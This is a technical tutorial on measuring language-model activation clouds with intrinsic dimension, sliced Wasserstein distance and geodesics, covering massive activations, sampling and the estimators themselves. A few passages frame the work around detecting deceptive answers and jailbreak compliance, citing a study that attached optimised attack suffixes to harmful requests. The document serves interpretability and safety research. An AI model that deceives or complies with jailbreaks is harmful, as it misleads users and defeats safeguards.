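# Comparing model behaviours in activation space with intrinsic dimension, sliced Wasserstein distance and geodesics

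## Activation clouds, manifolds and the three measurements

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and uses the last of them to predict the next piece of text. Researchers can record the intermediate lists, which they call activations. Each recording is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and recordings from many inputs form a cloud of points. If a model answers honestly in some runs and deceptively in others, each kind of run has its own cloud, and researchers can compare the two geometrically.

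This section covers three measurements of activation clouds. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a cloud locally. Sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two clouds are. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points along the surface where the data lie.

The tools are much older than language models. Gaspard Monge posed the problem behind the Wasserstein distance in 1781, when he asked how to move earth with the least work, and Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942. Statisticians began to estimate intrinsic dimension from data around 1970. Geodesics entered data analysis around 2000 with manifold learning, a family of methods for finding curved, low-dimensional structure in data. One approach, described by Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013), estimates the geodesic distance between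 every pair of data points and then draws a low-dimensional map that preserves those distances.

### From tokens to a cloud

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a stored vector for each one. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) writes the starting vector at position *i* as the token's stored vector plus a vector that encodes the position. Many newer models encode position during the attention step instead. Each layer then adds two updates to the vector. The attention update draws on the vectors at other positions, and the feed-forward update depends only on the vector at position *i*. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in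 the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. The ambient dimension is the number of entries in that vector, which is 4,096 in Mistral 7B, an open model.

One prompt gives one activation vector at each layer and position. An activation cloud is the set of vectors collected under one condition by running many inputs through the model and recording the activation at a fixed layer and position. For example, in *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) filled 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", with each of the seven weekdays. This gave them 140 prompts and 140 activations at the weekday token.

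### Seven weekdays on a circle

The standard example of a shape inside such a cloud is a circle formed by the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched the activations of Mistral 7B and GPT-2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and grouped the dictionary directions that point similar ways. One group was active for days of the week. When they plotted the part of the activations captured by this group in a suitable plane, the seven days lay around a circle in calendar order.

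A circle in a 4,096-dimensional space has several kinds of dimension. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, separate them for brain recordings, and the distinction applies directly to model activations. The ambient dimension is the number of recorded values. The intrinsic dimension of a ring is one, because a single angle locates any point on it. The embedding dimension is the number of straight axes the ring spreads over, which is two if it lies flat and three or more if it bends. The weekday ring bends. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted Mistral's weekdays in three dimensions and saw a loop that weaves up and down through the third, which the flat plot had hidden. Effective rank and other measures based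 on variance reflect embedding dimension, so they are higher than the intrinsic dimension for a shape like this.

A manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, as a short stretch of a ring looks like a straight line and a small patch of a sphere looks like a plane. An activation manifold is the smooth, lower-dimensional surface that a cloud of activations is assumed to lie on or near. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points along the manifold. On the weekday ring, the geodesic from Monday to Thursday passes Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the inside of the ring, where there are no weekdays.

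The ring of weekdays may actually be seven separate clusters. Engels and colleagues noted that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, though they also saw phrases like "very late on Monday" land slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues measured that effect in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart around the circle, and naming a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. On this evidence, the smooth ring is a curve that investigators draw through the seven clusters. Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not carry over to continuous quantities such as colour or temperature.

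### How complex, how far apart, how connected

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the points of one cloud vary. Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. The sliced version compares the clouds through many one-dimensional projections. Geodesic length is the length of the shortest path between two points that stays within the regions the data occupy.

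Two clouds can match on one of these properties and differ sharply on another. The example here is an ideal ring of radius 1, densely filled with points, with two marked points that lie 0.06 apart. The table compares this ring with three altered copies.

| Altered copy | Intrinsic dimension (ring, copy) | Wasserstein distance | Shortest path between the marked points (ring, copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
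| The ring moved sideways by 10 | 1, 1 | 10 | 0.06, 0.06 |
| The ring thickened into a flat band 0.02 wide | 1, 2 | under 0.01 | 0.06, 0.06 |
| The ring cut open between the marked points | 1, 1 | under 0.02 | 0.06, 6.2 |

Thickening the ring adds a second coordinate but moves no point by more than 0.01. Cutting it removes one per cent of the circumference, so the remaining points hardly have to shift to fill the gap, but the route between the marked points now goes all the way round. Someone who computed only the sliced Wasserstein distance would rank the sideways move as by far the largest change, although it doesn't change the ring's shape.

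Sideways moves of this kind happen in real models. Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and measured the activations in the plane of the circle. Activations for a single weekday scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then swapped the other six weekdays into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. Two clouds of "Monday" activations from different kinds of text could therefore lie far apart even if the model arranges the week the same way in both.

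### The manifold hypothesis

The idea that a surface underlies the activation cloud depends on the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. For example, each photograph of a face has thousands of pixels, but *Delaunay Weighted Two-sample Test for High-dimensional Data by Incorporating Geometric Information* (2024) cites an estimate of 10 to 20 for the intrinsic dimension of one collection of face photographs.

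The manifold hypothesis cannot fail when stated this loosely, because a curve with enough wiggles passes through any finite set of points. Fefferman and colleagues limit the wiggles by asking whether some manifold of dimension *d*, with volume at most *V* and reach at least *τ*, comes within a stated mean squared distance of the data. Reach is the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally close to every point on the circle, and a tighter bend means a smaller reach.

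Whether a language model's representations lie on a manifold may depend on the layer. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the stored token vectors, before any layer has acted on them. Their test counts how many tokens lie within a radius *r* of a chosen token. On a *d*-dimensional manifold, that number grows roughly as *r* to the power *d*, so a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of *r* has slope *d*. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold of limited curvature. The test produced highly significant rejections for all four models (GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B).

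Mabrok accepts this and proposes that the manifold forms in later layers, citing estimates of intrinsic dimension at 1 to 3 per cent of the ambient dimension in six smaller models. This support is weaker than it looks, because an estimator of intrinsic dimension returns a number for any cloud, whether or not the points lie on a manifold. A low estimate therefore doesn't test the hypothesis. Robinson and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the length of prompt and response, irregularities among the token vectors carry through a generic transformer into its output. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses "manifold" for curved, low-dimensional structures that activations appear to lie on, and adopts the strict mathematical definition as a working assumption, which seems sensible.

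### Directions and curves

Much of interpretability starts from a simpler idea, the linear representation hypothesis that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space. An early sign was that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Only the strong form is easy to refute, and they list the weekday circle among its counterexamples.

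Projecting the circle onto any single line mixes days from opposite halves of the week, because the days run up the line and then back down. Two directions are enough to keep the days separate. Engels and colleagues therefore reject only the claim that each concept occupies a one-dimensional line. They keep the hypothesis's other claim, that an activation is a sum of a few separate parts, and let each part have several dimensions.

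Two standard tools rely on the linear picture. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Steering means changing activations during a run, most simply by adding a fixed vector, to change the model's output.

Linear probes mostly still work when activations lie on a curve, but steering is more easily disrupted. A straight cut can separate any one corner of a heptagon from the other six, so seven probes could identify the seven days perfectly without revealing that the days form a circle. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending even helps linear operations. If a model stores a quantity *z* along a simple arc, a linear readout can recover *z*. If the curve also winds through extra dimensions in proportion to *z*², *z*³ and so on, linear readouts can recover those as well. Steering adds a vector, which moves the activation in a straight line and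 can carry it off the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that straight-line steering between two weekdays made the model's probability jump between days that are not neighbours.

A model's activations can lie on a curve that the model does not use in its computation. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that Qwen represents numbers on a curved manifold but compares them along a single direction. There is stronger evidence that models use the circle on which they represent weekdays. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, overwrote the activation's position on the circle with that of another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer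 almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from another question. GPT-2 also represents weekdays on a circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

### Three meanings of "behaviour"

Investigators who say that they compare behaviours may be running any of three experiments.

An investigator may give one model different prompts. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) kept a context containing several dates fixed and changed only the question at the end. When the question was about the order of the dates, a circle fitted the activations best. When it was about seasons, separate clusters fitted best. This method lets the investigator control the condition, but the clouds differ in prompt wording as well as behaviour.

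Investigators may instead sort one model's runs by output, with refusals in one cloud and compliant answers in the other. This is closer to the ordinary sense of "behaviour", but the investigator no longer chooses which prompts end up in which cloud. Wurgaft and colleagues treat the output itself as the behaviour, defining it as the model's probability distribution over a set of answers. These distributions form a second space with its own distances, which they compare with activation space.

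Researchers may also compare differently trained models on the same prompts, as Tiblias and colleagues did with instruction-tuned models and their base models. Of the three measurements, the distance between clouds is the most fragile here. The smallest GPT-2 has activations of length 768 and Mistral 7B of length 4,096, so the Wasserstein distance between their clouds is undefined until someone maps one space into the other. Even when the lengths match, two models trained from different random starts need not use the same axes. Rotating one cloud about the origin does not change its intrinsic dimension or path lengths, but it can move each point by up to twice that point's distance from the origin. For example, if two identical rings of radius 1 coincide, centred 10 from the origin, a half turn of one about the origin can raise the distance between them from 0 to 20.

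## Collecting activations that can be compared

Two activation clouds can differ because of the behaviour being studied or because of anything else that differed between the recordings, such as the topic and length of the prompts, the wording of the answers or the training of the model. All three measurements are as sensitive to these other factors as to behaviour, so the investigator has to rule them out while collecting the data.

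### Fixing the contrast and checking it

The first step is to decide what should differ between the clouds. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, compared two versions of each of five open models, one trained on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

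Linear probes separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.9997 in every model. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Zolfaghari then trained two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes separated those as well, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. Each fine-tuning run changes the activations in its own detectable way, whatever the training data contain. Comparisons between separately trained models therefore need a control pair like this one, to test whether the behaviours lie further apart than the controls do. Comparing two kinds of prompt within one model avoids this problem, but then differences in the text can also separate the activations.

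The next step is to confirm from the outputs that the behaviours differ. Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, attached an optimised attack suffix to each of 800 harmful requests and sent them to Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The model refused 752 of them and complied harmfully with 47. If Xu had labelled the responses by prompt, 94 per cent of the "jailbroken" cloud would have been refusals. Xu instead counted a response as harmful compliance only if a safety classifier flagged it and a separate detector found no refusal, and dropped the ambiguous cases. This left a cloud of 47 points, which is very small for any geometric measurement.

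Zolfaghari's labels come from the training data, and the outputs support them less well. In a follow-up experiment, an automatic score marked 43 to 53 per cent of answers as wrong in the versions trained on correct answers. The score was crude and the training settings may have differed from the main runs, but "honest" here describes the model's training data better than its behaviour.

### Prompts, lengths and wording

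Ideally, both conditions use the same prompts. When the investigator sorts runs by output, this is often impossible, and the next best option is to match the prompts on topic, format and length.

An easy check is to run both sets of text through one unmodified model. When Zolfaghari did this, probes still separated the correct answers from the wrong ones with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.84. The weights were the same for both sets, so the text alone must account for that separation.

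Answer length did not explain the main probe's performance. A probe given only the length of the answer scored 0.49 to 0.52, and a probe given only a measure of vocabulary variety scored 0.58 to 0.59. Matching the two sets on length lowered the main probe's AUC by at most 0.003.

### Layer and component

Early layers mostly represent the input tokens and the last layers mostly represent the next word, so researchers studying behaviour usually use the layers in between. They have to choose the layer using training data or an earlier study, because the best of 36 layers will look good by luck alone. Xu chose it on the training portion and found the clearest separation at layer 9 of 16. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) used layer 14 throughout their main experiments.

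Within a layer, the investigator can record the running vector (the residual stream) or one of the two updates the layer adds to it. The running vector is the usual choice because it holds everything computed so far. An update suits questions about where a behaviour arises because it isolates what one layer contributes. Clouds of running vectors are not comparable with clouds of updates because their scales differ.

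Much software stores the starting vector as layer 0, while some authors count the first layer as 0, so "layer 7" may refer to neighbouring layers in two different papers.

### Which tokens to record

The activation at the last prompt token gives one vector per prompt, taken before the model generates any output. In a chat format, this is usually the same formatting token for every prompt, so differences between the vectors don't come from the token's identity. But the model's behaviour may not be settled until later, during generation.

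Activations from response tokens are closer to the behaviour, but they also reflect the wording of the response. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases, and this shared wording can make their cloud of activations compact, largely independently of the refusing itself. Xu averaged over the first eight response tokens, citing earlier work that found safety behaviour concentrated there. Using a fixed number of tokens also keeps response length from affecting the average.

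Mahadik and Skapars averaged activations over all output tokens, which smooths out differences between individual words but can move a point off the activation manifold. For example, the average of seven points spaced evenly around a ring lies in its empty centre. Using a single token position is therefore safer for intrinsic dimension and geodesics. There is little evidence on which choice works best. Mahadik and Skapars report that last-token pooling looked better in preliminary tests of how well probes transfer between datasets, but they did not compare the options systematically.

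### Massive activations and outlier coordinates

Averaging over a whole text is riskier because, in most language models, a few coordinates of a few tokens take values far above the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in Llama 2 7B these values appear at layer 2, stay in the same coordinates and remain nearly constant until layer 30.

Definitions of massive activations vary. Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, use the original criterion, which requires a value to be at least 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median magnitude. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, require a value to be more than 100 and more than 10 times the median. The largest values they saw in Llama 3.2 1B were about 400.

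Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that the first token's activation jumps at layer 7 in the 4B and 8B models of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. In the 4B model, the jump occurred for every kind of input they tried, from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the jump in the 8B and 14B models to the feed-forward update of the same layer. They also found that late layers cancel the massive values by adding values of the opposite sign. The table converts their block numbers to layers, counted from 1.

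| Model | Layers | Massive values appear at | Cancelled at | Vocabulary affected when placed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 | 99.93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 | 98.40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 | 99.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 | 99.65% |

The last column shows that position matters far more than meaning. At the first position, attention has no earlier tokens to use, so its update is the same linear function of the token's vector in every prompt. Sun and colleagues found that this function pushes almost any token's vector towards one direction, which an early feed-forward update then amplifies. The resulting vectors point in nearly the same direction, so they contain very little information about the prompt.

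Papers don't always agree on which layer the jump occurs at. Shi and colleagues put it at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, while Mao and colleagues put it at the second layer of a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Plotting the largest coordinate at every layer and position takes minutes and shows where the jump occurs in the model being studied.

Massive activations can occur at full stops and newlines as well as at the first token. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral 7B they occur at the first full stop, unless the text opens with the special token that marks its beginning, in which case they occur at that token instead.

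Coordinates that are unusually large at every token are better called outlier coordinates. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found large values in every token's vector in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. A difference in criteria may explain why other work finds massive activations at only a few tokens. Ngnawé and colleagues studied models that process images, and compared the original criterion for massive activations with one that measures a token's largest coordinate against the rest of its vector. The second criterion flagged 83 to 100 per cent of image tokens in 21 of 25 models, while the original flagged at most 1 per cent.

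A large difference in one coordinate can dominate Euclidean distance because the formula squares each difference before adding them. Suppose two activations differ by 1 in 4,095 coordinates and by 100 in the remaining one. The squared distance is 4,095 + 10,000, and that one coordinate accounts for 71 per cent of it. An outlier coordinate that has the same value in every activation doesn't affect the distance, because subtraction removes it.

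### A cloud that measures prompt length

Suppose the first token has the value 10,000 in one coordinate and all other tokens have about 0 there. The average in that coordinate is then about 200 for a prompt of 50 tokens, 100 for 100 tokens and 50 for 200 tokens.

Suppose also that the other 4,095 coordinates of the averages vary independently between prompts, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a cloud with equal numbers of the three lengths, the one large coordinate accounts for 99 per cent of the variance. The effective rank is close to 1, and the cloud looks like a line with the prompts in order of length. If deceptive answers are longer than honest ones, their clouds will also lie far apart.

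Something like this may have happened in Zolfaghari's study, which averaged over every token except padding. The effective rank of the combined honest and dishonest activations fell to 1.06 at layer 2 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 5 in Qwen2.5 7B. Layer 5 is one of the two layers where Sun and colleagues saw massive values appear in Qwen2.5 7B, and layer 2 matches what Mao and colleagues found in the DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1 8B. In the Gemma 2 models, the effective rank never fell below 60.

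Zolfaghari treats the contrast as a difference in how the architectures represent the honest and dishonest conditions, but does not settle on a mechanism. Massive activations would be a simpler explanation. Gemma 2 normalises each update before adding it to the running vector, and when Sun and colleagues trained their own model with that design, its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520. Recomputing the effective rank without the first token would test this explanation.

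### Comparing the remedies

The table shows the results of applying three remedies to the example. The middle column gives the large coordinate's share of the squared distance between a 50-token and a 200-token prompt. The last column gives the typical distance between two prompts of equal length.

| Treatment | Share due to the large coordinate | Distance between two 50-token prompts, two 200-token prompts |
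|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 9.0, 9.0 |
| Drop the first token from the average | 0% | 9.0, 9.0 |
| Standardise each coordinate | under 0.1% | 90, 90 |
| Normalise each averaged vector | 0.3% | 0.045, 0.18 |

Dropping the first token's activations works best here, and it leaves the other coordinates in their original units. The token itself has to stay in the model's input, because otherwise the next token moves into first position and its activations become massive instead. Dropping only the first token misses massive activations at full stops, so a better rule is to leave out every token whose largest coordinate exceeds a stated threshold. Averages over response tokens already exclude the start of the prompt.

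Leaving a token out of the analysis does not affect the model's output, but suppressing the token's values while the model runs can. When Shi and colleagues zeroed the largest coordinates of the massive token in a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, the model's score on a science test fell from 87 to 29 per cent.

Standardising means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It handles outlier coordinates at every token, which dropping the first token does not do. But it gives the same weight to every coordinate, including those that hardly vary, and distances are no longer in the units of the original activations. After standardising, the large coordinate still orders the prompts by length, so a probe could use it. Both clouds must share one set of means and standard deviations, because standardising each cloud separately would erase most of the difference between them.

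Normalising divides each vector by its own length. The argument for it is that most models do nearly the same thing before each update, so the update depends mainly on the vector's direction. But in the example, it shrinks the vectors of short prompts four times as much as those of long ones, because their large coordinate is four times as big. A cloud of short prompts would then look tighter just because the prompts are short. Normalising each token before averaging largely avoids this, since no token can then contribute more than an equal share.

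For most comparisons, the sensible default is to exclude massive tokens, measure in the original units, then repeat the measurement on standardised data. If the two results differ, a few coordinates are probably dominating the result.

### Held-out data and dependent samples

The investigator should set aside part of the data before choosing the layer, the scaling or anything else. The split must keep all of a text's tokens on the same side, because they are not independent samples. They share a topic and a style, and the preceding text shifts their activations together, as it did in Gupta and colleagues' weekday measurements.

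A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of the loss. If each text supplies *m* tokens and any two from the same text have correlation *ρ*, then *N* tokens give about as precise an estimate of an average as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With 100 texts of 200 tokens each and a correlation of 0.1, the 20,000 tokens are equivalent to about 960 independent ones.

Different answers to the same question are also related, so they belong on the same side of the split. Grouping by question lowered the AUC of Zolfaghari's probes by at most 0.02. New wording lowered it much more, to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions, which suggests that the probes had learned phrasing more than honesty. A held-out set should therefore include new phrasings as well as new questions.

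A lightly fine-tuned model differs little from its base model, so running the same prompts through both gives pairs of almost identical points. Pooling them doubles the number of points but adds little information. It also distorts estimates of intrinsic dimension, because each point's nearest neighbour is often the matching point from the other model. Zolfaghari found that even a single model can produce identical averaged vectors when answers are short or follow a template. If duplicates appear in both the training and test data, a probe can score well by matching them, so Zolfaghari kept each group of duplicates on one side of the split.

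### Shuffling the labels

Two finite clouds always differ somewhat, even when both come from the same distribution. A null comparison shows how large a difference to expect by chance. The investigator pools the two clouds, shuffles the labels while keeping the group sizes, and repeats the whole measurement, perhaps 999 times. The p-value is then (1 + k)/1,000, where k is the number of shuffles that match or exceed the real result. In each shuffle, all tokens from one text must be given the same label. If the investigator picked the best layer in the real data, each shuffle must also pick its own best layer.

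When the same prompts appear under both conditions, the data are paired, and the shuffle should swap labels only within each prompt. Suppose 100 prompts are run under two behaviours, and one coordinate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10. The second behaviour always raises it by 1. Shuffling all 200 labels freely gives a difference between the two averages with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the real difference of 1 looks like noise. Swapping the labels within each prompt at random reduces that standard deviation to 0.1, so the real difference is ten standard deviations from zero.

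Paired shuffling needs enough prompts to produce a small p-value. Five prompts allow 32 arrangements of the labels, but swapping every label in an arrangement leaves the distance between the clouds unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 16.

Shuffling the labels tests only whether they matter at all. Zolfaghari's probes scored 0.495 to 0.500 on shuffled labels, as expected. But the two control models trained on irrelevant data would also have easily beaten that baseline, so beating it doesn't show whether honesty caused the difference.

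## Estimating intrinsic dimension

Estimators of intrinsic dimension use the same rule as Robinson and colleagues' test of token vectors. If points cover a *d*-dimensional surface evenly, the number of points within a small distance *r* of any one of them grows as *r* to the power *d*, like the volume of a *d*-dimensional ball. So *d* can be estimated from the distances between a point and its neighbours.

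### TwoNN

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses only the ratio *m* = *r*₂/*r*₁ for each point, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

Suppose the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour. The ball of radius *r*₂ around a point then contains exactly one other point, the nearest neighbour, which is equally likely to be anywhere inside it. The ratio *m* exceeds some number *x* only if that neighbour lies in the smaller ball of radius *r*₂/*x*, which takes up a fraction *x*^(−*d*) of the volume. Therefore

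*P*(*m* ≤ *x*) = 1 − *x*^(−*d*).

The density has dropped out, so the formula is the same in crowded and sparse regions. It also implies that ln *m* follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/*d*. To estimate *d*, the investigator averages ln *m* over all *N* points and inverts the result:

*d* = *N* / Σ ln *m*.

For example, suppose five points have ratios of 1.10, 1.25, 1.05, 1.40 and 1.20. Their logarithms are 0.095, 0.223, 0.049, 0.336 and 0.182, which add up to 0.886. The estimate is 5/0.886, or about 5.6.

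Five points are far too few for a precise estimate. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact confidence interval when the ratios are independent. For these five points, it runs from 1.8 to 11.6. With 5,000 points, it would extend about 3 per cent either side of the estimate.

Several formulas are called TwoNN. Denti and colleagues replace *N* with *N* − 1, which removes a small upward bias. Facco and colleagues sort the ratios, let *F* be the fraction of ratios no larger than *m*, and plot −ln(1 − *F*) against ln *m*. The points should lie on a straight line through the origin with slope *d*. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a version that averages −ln(1 − *F*)/ln *m* over the points, and a shortcut equivalent to using only the median ratio. The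 table applies all of them to the five ratios above. The two versions marked with an asterisk leave out the largest ratio, because its *F* is 1, which makes −ln(1 − *F*) infinite.

| Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|
| *N* / Σ ln *m* | 5.6 |
| (*N* − 1) / Σ ln *m* | 4.5 |
| Slope of the fitted line* | 6.2 |
| Average of −ln(1 − *F*)/ln *m** | 5.5 |
| ln 2 / ln(median ratio) | 3.8 |

With thousands of well-behaved points, the differences between the formulas mostly disappear. They can return when the constant-density assumption fails, because the formulas weight extreme ratios differently.

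### Using more neighbours

The *k*-NN maximum-likelihood estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, extends the same reasoning to *k* neighbours. Let *T*ⱼ be the distance from a point to its *j*-th nearest neighbour. If the density is constant out to the *k*-th neighbour, the *k* − 1 closer ones are scattered evenly through the ball of radius *T*ₖ, and each ln(*T*ₖ/*T*ⱼ) again averages 1/*d*. The estimate at that point is

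*d* = (*k* − 2) / Σ ln(*T*ₖ/*T*ⱼ), summing over *j* from 1 to *k* − 1.

Many authors divide by the number of terms, which gives a numerator of *k* − 1. Using *k* − 2 instead makes the estimates average to the true dimension when the assumptions hold.

Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates from individual points to get a single estimate. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani instead proposed pooling the logarithms from all points and inverting once. Denti and colleagues show that this follows from treating the whole dataset as one likelihood.

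Denti and colleagues also introduced Gride, which compares the distances to two neighbours further out, usually the *k*-th and the 2*k*-th. With *μ* = *r*₂ₖ/*r*ₖ, constant density implies the probability density

*f*(*μ*) = *d*(*μ*^*d* − 1)^(*k*−1) / [*B*(*k*, *k*) *μ*^((2*k*−1)*d*+1)],

where *B* is the beta function, a standard normalising constant. No formula gives the best *d* directly, so software searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. As *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes, Gride with *k* = 1 is TwoNN.

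For large *k*, *μ*^*d* is close to 2, because the ball out to the 2*k*-th neighbour holds twice as many points as the ball out to the *k*-th. If the 64th neighbour is typically 1.05 times as far away as the 32nd, *d* is about ln 2/ln 1.05, or 14.

Varying *k* shows how the estimate changes with scale, which is the main reason to use Gride. Larger neighbourhoods give steadier estimates that are less sensitive to noise, but they require the density to be constant over a larger region. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) handles this trade-off by choosing a separate neighbourhood size for each point.

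Researchers who want a single estimate choose *k* by different rules. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) looks for a range of *k* over which the estimate is stable and lists the chosen value for every model. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) uses the *k* at which the estimate, averaged over layers, levels off at its maximum, a rule that favours high estimates. Dimensions from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

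Estimators can also disagree on the same activations. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) computed TwoNN and the *k*-NN maximum-likelihood estimator with *k* = 50 across models, layers, datasets and training methods. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.7, so one accounts for only about half the variance in the other. Janapati and Ji treat this as a sanity check on TwoNN, but the check is weak because both estimators assume locally constant density and could share the errors that assumption causes.

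### Linear measures of dimension

Effective rank and the participation ratio measure something else: how many straight directions carry a cloud's variance. Both start from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the cloud varies most. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue, *λ*, of the cloud's covariance matrix. The participation ratio is

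(Σ *λ*)² / Σ *λ*².

If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is 10. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the values after dividing each by their total, which also gives 10 in this case. The original definition uses singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, but some authors use the eigenvalues. For a cloud with eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the effective rank is 1.36 using singular values and 1.06 using eigenvalues, and the participation ratio is 1.02.

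These measures can far exceed the intrinsic dimension of a curve. The closed curve with coordinates cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t* and so on up to cos 5*t*, sin 5*t* has intrinsic dimension 1, like the weekday ring. But its ten coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so its participation ratio and effective rank are both exactly 10.

Local PCA is a compromise between the two approaches. It applies PCA to the points in a small neighbourhood and counts the directions that carry most of the variance. On a stretch covering one-twentieth of this curve, a single direction carries about 97 per cent of the variance, so local PCA correctly gives a dimension of one. The investigator has to choose the neighbourhood size and a variance cut-off, and each neighbourhood must contain more points than the dimension being measured.

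Linear and neighbour-based measures can move in opposite directions on real activations, so a result reported only as "dimensionality" is ambiguous. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a language model that refines its internal vectors over 32 repeated steps before writing an answer. On grade-school mathematics and Python problems, the vectors that led to correct answers had a lower effective rank (a linear measure) than those that led to wrong ones, but a higher intrinsic dimension (a neighbour-based measure).

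### Too few points

Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle published the best-known sample-size limit in 1992. It applies to the correlation dimension, which investigators estimate by counting the pairs of points closer than *r* and measuring how fast the count grows with *r*. In a cloud of diameter *D* and dimension *d*, the fraction of pairs closer than *r* is about (*r*/*D*)^*d*. *N* points form roughly *N*²/2 pairs, and at least one pair must be closer than *r* for there to be anything to count. Measuring the growth over a tenfold range of distances requires *r* to go down to *D*/10, so the largest dimension the method can return is about 2 log₁₀ *N*. For 5,000 points, that is 7.4. A dimension of 25 would need about three trillion points.

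The limit doesn't apply directly to TwoNN, which uses ratios of neighbouring distances and doesn't require a tenfold range. Facco and colleagues drew 2,500 points from a 14-dimensional cube and estimated its dimension as 13.9, although the limit for that many points would be 6.8. However, they had joined opposite faces of the cube to remove its edges, which real point clouds have.

Edges matter because neighbourhoods are large in high dimensions. With 5,000 points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the point nearest the centre is typically about 0.01 away in two dimensions and 0.84 away in 50. In 50 dimensions, more than 99 per cent of the volume also lies within 0.1 of the surface, so nearly every point has empty space on one side and the assumption of constant density fails almost everywhere.

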